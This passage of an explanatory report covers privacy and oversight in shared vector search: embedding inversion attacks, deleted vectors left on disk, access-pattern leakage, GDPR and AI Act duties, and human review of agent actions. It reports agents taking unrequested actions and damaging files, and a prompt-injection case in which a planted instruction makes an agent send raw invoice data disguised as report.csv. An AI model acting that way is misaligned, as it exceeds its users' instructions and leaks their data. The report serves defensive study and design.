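They also suggest changing the secrets regularly, so that an attacker can't collect enough pairs under any one of them. Kurilenko's results cast doubt on this remedy. His system, SHARD, leaves a short part of each embedding unchanged and rotates the rest with a secret key. He compared two versions of a store that had different keys and shared 25% to 90% of their records. Using the unchanged part, or just the length of the rotated part, he could match at least 99.96% of the shared records. An attacker who matches records this way can carry pairs collected under the old key over to the new one. Rotating whole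 embeddings of equal length avoids these two weaknesses, but it still preserves the similarities between records. Kurilenko could match records using those similarities too, though less reliably when many records had changed.

SHARD sorts documents into cells and gives each cell its own key, which is meant to make pairs less useful to an attacker. With one key, an attacker needed 32 pairs to identify 90% of the records. With 256 keys, the attacker needed 8,192 pairs spread across the collection. This is still only 32 pairs per key, so an attacker who knows many documents on one subject could concentrate on a few cells. Kurilenko describes the result as a trade-off, not a guarantee of privacy.

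If the provider must not learn the embeddings, Nouyep and colleagues recommend considering cryptographic search, which is slower. Kurilenko encrypted each query homomorphically and had the server score 128 candidates. This took 2.4 to 3.0 seconds on one computer, and the server's reply was about 30 megabytes. The encryption covered only the query and the scores, and only the rotation protected the stored documents.

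Encryption also doesn't necessarily hide which records a search returns. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, showed that this alone can reveal information to a server, because records that often appear in the same results are probably about the same subject. Given the topics of 1% of the records, the server could infer topics with accuracy ranging from 27.8% to 84.3% across four collections. In a clinic's store, this could reveal which records concern heart disease. The leak persisted in a system that used distance-comparison-preserving encryption. Some cryptographic methods also hide the returned records, but they require more computing and data transfer.

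Ordinary vector stores offer less protection than any of these schemes. According to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026), the major vendors encrypt disks and network connections but not the vectors their software searches.

### A second layer behind the filter

Tenant secrets are still useful as a backup for a tenant filter. Suppose the hosting company gives the wholesaler, the law firm and the clinic a secret each, and a programmer forgets the filter on one search. The search applies the wholesaler's secret to the buyer's question about supply contracts, so the law firm's notes score close to zero and the wholesaler's contract ranks first. The search also needs a minimum score to keep out other tenants' documents when the wholesaler has fewer matching documents than the search requests.

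Per-tenant secrets could also protect a shared answer cache. A secret salt failed to stop planted replies partly because the attacker and the victim used the same salt. If each tenant's questions go through a different transformation, one tenant's planted entry should score far below the similarity threshold for another tenant's question.

The server still has to choose the right secret for each request, and it has to base that choice on the authenticated session, just as it would for a tenant identifier. If it uses the law firm's secret for a request from the buyer, the buyer can search the law firm's documents.

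Nor do the secrets protect a fetch by number, which involves no similarity search, so that path still needs its own ownership check.

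## What stored vectors reveal, and what remains after deletion

Tenant filters and ownership checks limit what people can get through the software. They don't stop someone who copies the underlying files, such as a thief with a backup or a dishonest administrator. Many companies regard the embeddings in those files as harmless lists of numbers, but attackers can often turn them back into text. The embeddings can also stay on disk long after a customer asks for them to be deleted.

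### Guess, embed, compare and correct

No formula turns an embedding back into text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treated the problem as a search instead. If e is the stolen embedding and f the embedding model, the attacker looks for:

recovered text = the text x with the highest sim(f(x), e)

Nobody can try every possible text, so their program, Vec2Text, keeps improving a guess:

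1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings reads e and writes a first guess.
2. The attacker computes the guess's embedding with f.
3. A second model reads the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a corrected guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 to bring the guess's embedding closer to e.

If the original was "The patient moved to Leeds on Friday", the first guess might be "A patient went to York". The difference between the two embeddings then helps the second model correct the city and add the missing day.

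The best version kept several guesses at once and made 50 rounds of corrections. Its success depended heavily on text length, which the table gives in tokens.

| Embedding model | Length of text | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| GTR | 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| OpenAI's ada-002 | about 81 tokens | 8.0% |

An inexact result can still reveal a lot. In a test on clinical notes with invented names, the program recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, but 89% of the patients' full names.

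In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main findings above and confirmed that longer texts are harder to recover. They also recovered some strong passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding to capture.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained the same method on newer commercial models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization. The figure was 24.5% for general instructions, 14.4% for Wikipedia passages and 9.8% for code snippets. The health texts were short requests to a chatbot, often with stock phrasing, so the result doesn't carry over to patient records. But the researchers allowed only five rounds of corrections and kept one guess at a time, so an attacker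 who ran more rounds or kept more guesses might recover more.

### Recovery without the original model

Vec2Text needs a separately trained model for each embedding model. Elaasar and Lopes took about 60 hours on five graphics processors to train one for OpenAI's embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need this training. It works with any text embedding and recovers the key meaning of the text, but the attacker still has to send guesses to the original embedding model.

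*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) showed that an outsider can sometimes identify a company's embedding model from search results alone, even if the company keeps the model's name secret. The attacker sends a question to the service, runs the same question through each model on a list of candidates, and rules out those that return different documents. This works only if the attacker has the documents that the service searches and the service's model is on the list.

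The translation method from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* doesn't need access to the original model. It translates stolen vectors into the space of a model the attacker does have, so that a recovery program can extract information from them. GPT-4o judged that, with some pairs of models, this revealed information about up to 80% of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. The recovered text was rough; for example, "The following expense report is ready for approval" came back as a phrase about an upcoming expense statement.

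The attacker also needs many vectors. With 10,000 stolen vectors, the translation ranked the correct match first only 1% of the time, compared with 81% for 50,000. A small customer's vectors might therefore be too few for this method if the attacker has no others from the same embedding model.

### Why deleted vectors stay on disk

Many vector stores use a hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) index, which links each vector to some of its nearest neighbours. A search starts at one vector and keeps moving to a linked vector that is closer to the query. Removing a vector would break paths that other searches use, and repairing them takes time, so stores often just mark the record as deleted. Searches still pass through its vector but leave it out of the results.

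Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, a study from June, tested what this leaves behind. They put 5,000 Wikipedia excerpts into each of three systems and deleted 500:

- **Chroma** stopped returning the deleted records, but the researchers read all 500 vectors from its index file, almost unchanged.
- **FAISS**, a search library from Meta, has no delete function for the type of HNSW index they used, so an application can only hide a record.
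- **Weaviate** used more disk space after the deletion than before. The researchers couldn't read its file format, so this suggests that the vectors remained but doesn't prove it.

Some stores physically remove marked records in a later cleanup, which limits how long the vectors remain in the live index.

The researchers then ran Vec2Text on the 500 deleted vectors under four conditions. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, a measure of how much two texts overlap.

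| State of the deleted vectors | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No protection | 0.207 |
| Secret rotation | 0.073 |
| Secret rotation, after the attacker found its key | 0.215 |
| Standard encryption, after the key was destroyed | 0.000 |

### What a score near 0.2 means

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that series has L words and the two texts have m and n words, then:

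ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

The excerpts were up to 512 characters long, or about 85 words. If a recovered text was equally long, a score of 0.207 means about 18 words matched in order, and many of those could be words like "the" and "of".

The recovered texts may have been much shorter than the original excerpts. Seputis and colleagues note that the public Vec2Text model for this embedding model was trained on texts of at most 32 tokens, or roughly 24 words. A perfect copy of an excerpt's first 24 words would score only 2 × 24 / (24 + 85) = 0.44, and a score of 0.207 would mean that about 11 of the 24 words matched. The low score may therefore reflect the tool's limits more than the amount of information in the vectors.

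When Chakraborttii and colleagues added enough random noise to erase the original vector, the attack still scored 0.073, because any two English passages share some words. That score therefore represents chance, and the secret rotation reduced recovery to about that level. The attack scored even lower on encrypted vectors, probably because the encrypted bytes didn't form a usable embedding and the program wrote no ordinary text.

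The key to the rotation has to stay on a server for as long as searches use it, and a thief who finds it can undo the rotation completely. With standard encryption, if the only key is gone, there is no key for a thief to find.

Counting correct details gives a better idea of the harm than ROUGE-L does. The attack recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places from deleted biographies of 98 living people. It recovered 49.9% of surnames and 28.0% of diagnoses, but no dates of birth or record numbers, from 1,000 invented patient records.

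The program also makes up names. Given pure noise, it included a person's name in 42% of its outputs, and none of them was a real match. The recovered text is therefore a fluent passage on roughly the right subject, with true and false details mixed together. A reader who can check it against a staff list or a news report may be able to identify the person, but without such a check the text is poor evidence.

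The attack did badly on some material. It scored about 0.005 on real intensive-care notes, though retraining and a wider search raised this to 0.232 on notes held out for testing. It scored 0.020 on OpenAI embeddings. The low OpenAI score suggests that an attacker does need to know the embedding model, contrary to what Chakraborttii and colleagues conclude. They base their conclusion on the fact that three other models also rated the recovered texts as similar to the originals, but this doesn't test an attack on those models' vectors.

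Storing the numbers less precisely, as many companies do to save space, isn't a dependable defence either. Seputis and colleagues found that rounding to eight bits made recovery much harder without harming search, but in tests by Chakraborttii and colleagues it lowered the score only from 0.207 to 0.193.

### Learning topics from encrypted searches

Even a server that can't read any vectors can learn their topics from which records come back together, as Zhang, He and colleagues showed in their November 2026 study. The server sees only the record numbers that each search returns. If Qₐ is the set of searches that returned record a, and Q_b the set that returned record b, the server computes:

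link between a and b = |Qₐ ∩ Q_b| / |Qₐ ∪ Q_b|

Suppose searches 1, 2 and 3 at the clinic returned record 40, and searches 2 and 3 also returned record 41. Two of the three searches returned both records, so the strength of the link between them is 2/3. Records with strong links form groups.

The groups have no topic labels at first. The server can label them using the known topics of a few records, or by matching the sizes of the groups to the expected share of each topic. The table shows how often it assigned the right topic to a record, based on 2,000 searches that returned 100 records each.

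| Collection | Topics | Always guessing the commonest topic | Knowing only each topic's share | Knowing 1% of the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news stories) | 4 | 45.1% | 66.9% | 84.3% |
| Yahoo Answers (questions) | 10 | 31.8% | 36.1% | 64.9% |
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 21 | 9.6% | 7.3% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 100 | 5.3% | 1.9% | 27.8% |

Knowing 1% of the records helped the attack in every collection. With only the topic shares, the attack did worse than guessing in the two collections with the most topics, because many topics are about equally common and the server can't match the groups to topics. With 1% of the records known, the attack was right for 80.0% of the news stories after only 100 searches.

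The attack reveals the topics of records, not their text, and only for records that appear in at least one search result. The server also needs a complete list of possible topics and has to recognise the same record from one search to the next. Renumbering the records periodically weakened the attack considerably, but the researchers tested this only in simulation.

Hiding the pattern of searches is possible but slow. Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues (2026) tested four protected schemes on the same hardware in *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search*. Encryption that preserves the order of distances was about as fast as an unprotected search, but it reveals to the server which records are similar. EMVP, which fully encrypts the vectors and queries, was about four times slower than an unprotected search. It still answered 12 queries a second over 8.8 million passages, but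 it reveals which cluster of records each search targets. Only Tiptoe, which processes the whole collection for every query, also hides the cluster, and it took about 190 times as long as an unprotected search.

### How data protection law treats embeddings

Article 4 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The regulation doesn't mention embeddings, but an embedding of a patient's record, stored under the patient's number, fits that definition whether or not anyone can recover the text.

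An embedding with no such label is harder to classify. Under Recital 26, it is personal data if someone could identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and available technology. Each improvement in text recovery makes it harder to argue that such embeddings are anonymous. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, applied a similar test to AI models trained on personal data. The Board considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. This reasoning extends easily to stored embeddings, though the opinion doesn't settle their status.

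If embeddings are personal data, two duties to delete them apply. Article 17 lets people have their data erased in certain circumstances. Under Article 28, a company that processes data for another, as the hosting company does for the clinic, must delete or return all the personal data when the service ends, whichever the clinic chooses. It must also delete existing copies unless the law requires it to keep them.

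Neither article explains what counts as erasing a vector. Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that marking a record as deleted may not be enough, which is a reasonable reading of a duty to delete copies. They also cite the Board's Guidelines 5/2019 as requiring "verifiable and irreversible" erasure, but those guidelines concern when search engines must remove results, so they only weakly support a rule about databases.

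### When a customer leaves

Suppose the clinic ends its contract and the hosting company runs the delete command on all the clinic's records. Searches no longer return them, but the data may remain in several places.

| Place | What may remain | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Live index | Vectors marked as deleted | Rebuild the index without them |
| Backups | The whole index from before the clinic left | Let the backups expire, or destroy the key if they are encrypted |
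| Answer cache | Questions, their embeddings and the replies | Delete the entries by tenant identifier, and clean up the cache's own index |
| Logs | Questions, and the record numbers that each search returned | Delete them, or keep them only briefly |

Backups are the hardest to clear, because a provider can't easily remove one customer's data from an old copy of a shared index. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered text from a backup as well as they did from the live files.

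Destroying an encryption key can solve this problem. If the hosting company encrypts the clinic's vectors with a key it uses for no other customer, destroying that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including copies on tapes in a warehouse. NIST's guidelines on erasing storage media, SP 800-88, accept this method under certain conditions, including that the data was encrypted before it reached the media.

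Chakraborttii and colleagues' scheme doesn't clearly meet that condition. It encrypts a person's vectors when the person asks for deletion and then destroys the key, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 vectors. A backup made the day before the request could still contain readable vectors. They criticize rebuilding the index because a thief may already have copied the old files, but they acknowledge that their own scheme has the same problem.

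The company also has to destroy every copy of the key. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that a key deleted from SQLite, a common small database, can still be recoverable from disk, much as a deleted vector can. They recommend keeping keys in separate hardware.

Even a properly destroyed key leaves some things untouched:

- **Unencrypted copies.** An ordinary search needs readable vectors, so the server decrypts them in memory while the clinic is a customer. Anything that it wrote to a cache or log without encryption stays readable.
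- **Search records.** The attack by Zhang, He and colleagues never needed a key. Old logs of which records came back together might still show which ones concerned heart disease, though nobody has tested this on a customer who has left.
- **Rotated vectors.** If the tenant secret was only a rotation, an attacker with known examples may still be able to undo it.

A single key for the whole clinic also doesn't help when one patient asks for erasure, because destroying it would make every patient's vectors unreadable. The hosting company could give each patient a separate key, but would then have to manage thousands of them. Otherwise it has to rebuild the index without that patient's vectors and wait for the old backups to expire.

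## Where a person has to decide

The GDPR restricts how companies use scores to make decisions about people. Article 22 protects people from decisions that software makes alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A case about credit scores suggests that having an employee confirm each match isn't always enough to comply.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely a person is to repay a loan by assigning them to a group with similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as that group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers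 made the actual decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The calculation was automated, and a German court had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court therefore held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

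Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Court also wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender usually couldn't explain it either.

The ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders used the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same score might not count as a decision if lenders weighed it against other evidence and often departed from it.

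The same reasoning applies to a similarity score that a reviewer merely confirms. Suppose an employer's software compares the embedding of each résumé with that of the job description and recommends rejecting everyone who scores below 0.7. A recruiter confirms the list each morning and almost never changes it, so in practice the score determines who is rejected, even though it is formally only advisory.

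The judgment doesn't settle this case, because it concerned a score that one company sold to another. The gap in explanations that worried the Court might not arise within a single employer. But the EU's data protection regulators also say in their guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision. Frequent agreement alone doesn't prove that a review is a token gesture, since a careful recruiter would usually agree with an accurate score. For the review to be meaningful, the recruiter has to notice when the score is wrong.

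The European Commission has proposed weakening Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that a draft compromise between member states no longer contains that proposal.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in recruitment and credit scoring. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output.

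The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

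The wholesaler's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the wholesaler can choose for itself which requests a person reviews.

### What should trigger a review

Sending requests to a person when their score is low lets an attacker influence whether a review takes place. This approach is common because a low score suggests that the software is unsure. Suppose the support desk reviews account closures that score below 0.9. A customer with an unusual way of writing scores 0.8 and has to wait for a reviewer. A fraudster who copies the phrasing of a typical closure request scores close to 1, and the software closes the account at once.

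Low confidence can be a poor guide to which decisions need a person, even without an attacker. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) used a language model to label 120 tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. When Yan simulated rules that blocked one type of action, wrong labels let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have stopped. Sending low-confidence labels to a person reduced this only to 11%, because most of the wrong labels had high confidence.

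The alternative is to review a request because of its consequence. Four consequences usually justify a review:

- someone gains new access
- data leaves the tenant
- money leaves an account
- the system deletes something

The software has the function name and argument values before it makes the call, so it can check for these consequences without interpreting the request. The fraudster's closure request then goes to a reviewer whether it scores 0.6 or 0.99.

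Someone has to record each function's consequences in advance, rather than leave this to an embedding match. Yan tried giving each tool the label of the tool with the most similar text. This method got the main label right for 45.8% of tools, compared with 78.3% for a simple keyword search and 90.0% for the language model.

A low score can still trigger an extra review by a person, but no score may cancel a required review. The same limit applies to a match, which may narrow rights but not add any.

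### The workload

The staff time needed is easy to estimate:

hours per day = requests per day × share reviewed × minutes per review / 60

Suppose the hosting company handles 10,000 requests a day and 2% of them have one of the four consequences. Reviewing those 200 requests at three minutes each would take ten hours a day, a little more than one full-time job. Reviewing all 10,000 at the same pace would take 500 hours. If the company spread the ten hours over all of them, each would get 3.6 seconds.

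The result depends heavily on the 2%. At 5%, the reviews would take 25 hours. An attacker could also submit 1,000 refund requests to create 50 hours of work and pressure reviewers to hurry. Limiting how many requests each account can have waiting would reduce this risk.

Harmful requests may also be rare. If one in 1,000 reviewed requests is harmful, the reviewers will see one about every five days. Someone who approves everything would be right 99.9% of the time, so neither accuracy nor the approval rate shows whether the reviews work. The company could test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a harmful request that the software will never carry out.

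### How often reviewers catch a wrong match

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from face matching, where a reviewer confirms or rejects an embedding match. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) showed people pairs of faces, along with the result from FaceNet, a public model, on whether they matched. FaceNet treated two faces as a match if the distance between their embeddings was at most 0.40, and it was right for about 93% of the pairs.

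People generally did better with the model's verdicts than without them, but they often accepted wrong ones. As a group they did no better than the model alone, although some individuals did better. Adding a similarity rating slightly improved their overall results and made them more certain, but didn't help them reject wrong verdicts.

Scores can influence people even when they contain no information. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), 149 people compared a robber's face with three candidates. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the candidates' similarity to the robber at an average of 4.21, 3.58 and 3.20, respectively. All three candidates were presumably innocent, yet 110 participants picked one as the robber. However, 128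 participants did badly enough on an attention check to be excluded under the original plan, so trained examiners might do better.

A second reviewer helps less if they know the first one's verdict. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) found that earlier verdicts influenced 376 volunteers equally whether the verdicts seemed to come from a computer or a person. This supports the AI Act's requirement that two people verify a match separately.

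Reviewers may also fail to notice how much they rely on the software. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* reports that people relied more on the algorithm when masks hid part of the face, but remained just as confident.

Most of this research used volunteers with nothing at stake, which may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field. Three of the nine did too, and they found much weaker bias than the other six.

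In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system and were less likely to fix wrong ones when doing so took extra work. A review screen should therefore make rejecting a request as easy as approving it.

### The case against asking people

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Critics argue that people who see frequent prompts learn to approve them without reading, and that fixed rules or automatic checks are safer. The strongest evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this figure doesn't prove that users were careless.

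In one experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The automatic check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

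Anthropic was announcing a change to its own product, and the testers weren't protecting their own code. The company also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Outside tests found some limits to the automatic check. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built synthetic attacks, and the check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. In another evaluation, none of the 720 prompt injection attempts against Claude models succeeded with the check on. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average without it, so the models provided most of the protection.

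Frequent approval prompts also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, reduced prompts by 84%.

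Asking less often isn't enough, though the case against frequent prompts is convincing. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Yan found no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. In that study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Participants who had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. For the others, a model had already allowed eight of the requested actions. They decided on the remaining ten and blocked 53.9% of the seven unrequested ones. The session was too short to show the effect of hundreds of prompts.

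A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that the software then asked them about. Their "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since most people in every group were happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight.

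Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is consistent with reviewing only the 200 of 10,000 requests that have serious consequences.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Review screens often leave out the information that would reveal a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

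Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval screen on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
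| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, because each screen had only 20 users and the plausible range for the difference includes zero. Stating it made no difference when the violation depended on several linked steps. Since half the requests were unsafe, participants were probably more alert than a reviewer who sees one harmful request a week.

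Suppose a customer of the wholesaler has closed the card they paid with, so the usual rule that refunds go back to the original card can't apply. The assistant proposes paying £900 into a bank account. A screen that reads "Refund request, 96% match" gives the manager almost nothing to check. A useful screen would show:

| Item | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay £900 to a bank account ending in 2209 |
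| Tenant and record | Wholesaler, order 4417 |
| Requested by | A sales clerk, from the clerk's own session |
| Source of the account number | A support ticket from an unverified email address |
| Usual rule | Refund the original card |
| Can it be undone? | Probably not |

The source of the account number gives the manager a reason to call the customer at the phone number in the order record. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends that permission prompts show whether the user can recover from an action.

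The software should take these facts from its own records, because an attacker who has misled the agent can also influence how it describes the action. The approval should cover only the exact values on the screen, so if the account number changes afterwards, the software has to ask again. The payment system should separately check that the manager has the right to approve a refund of that size.

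### Requests that need no reviewer

Fixed rules can settle many requests before they reach a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sequence in which software first applies the rules that forbid an action and then those that allow it. Only the remaining requests go to a person. For the hosting company, this could work as follows:

| Request | Who or what settles it |
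|---|---|
| Read another tenant's record | A rule refuses it |
| Repeat a refund that the wholesaler has already paid | A rule refuses it |
| Read a document that the user may already see | A rule allows it |
| Refund the original card, within the clerk's limit | A rule allows it |
| Refund a different account | A manager decides |
| Give a new employee access to payroll | The person responsible for payroll decides |
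| Delete a departing customer's records | An authorised employee of that customer confirms it |

A person generally has to decide on payments, but the wholesaler can safely make an exception for the small refund because the rule fixes both the recipient and the maximum amount.

Cross-tenant reads are the clearest case for a fixed rule. The server can compare the two tenant identifiers exactly, so there is nothing for a person to judge. A review would add the risk that someone approves the request by mistake. The reviewer might also need to open one tenant's record to decide whether the other should see it, which would already disclose the data.

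Two tenants may want to share records. For example, the clinic could agree to let a law firm read certain files. Someone with authority at the clinic should approve this once, for named files and a fixed period, and the server can then enforce the agreement on every search. Neither the law firm nor an employee of the hosting company can approve the access.

Hossain and colleagues also tested an automatic gate, which tracked what data each file came from and blocked actions that broke the user's rule. With one agent, unsafe actions went through in 6 of 120 malicious runs, compared with 52 without the gate. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks with the gate, compared with 104 without it. The gate also blocked any action whose history it couldn't establish. When some records were missing, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. The researchers suggest sending these cases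 to a person instead, with a clear statement of what is missing.
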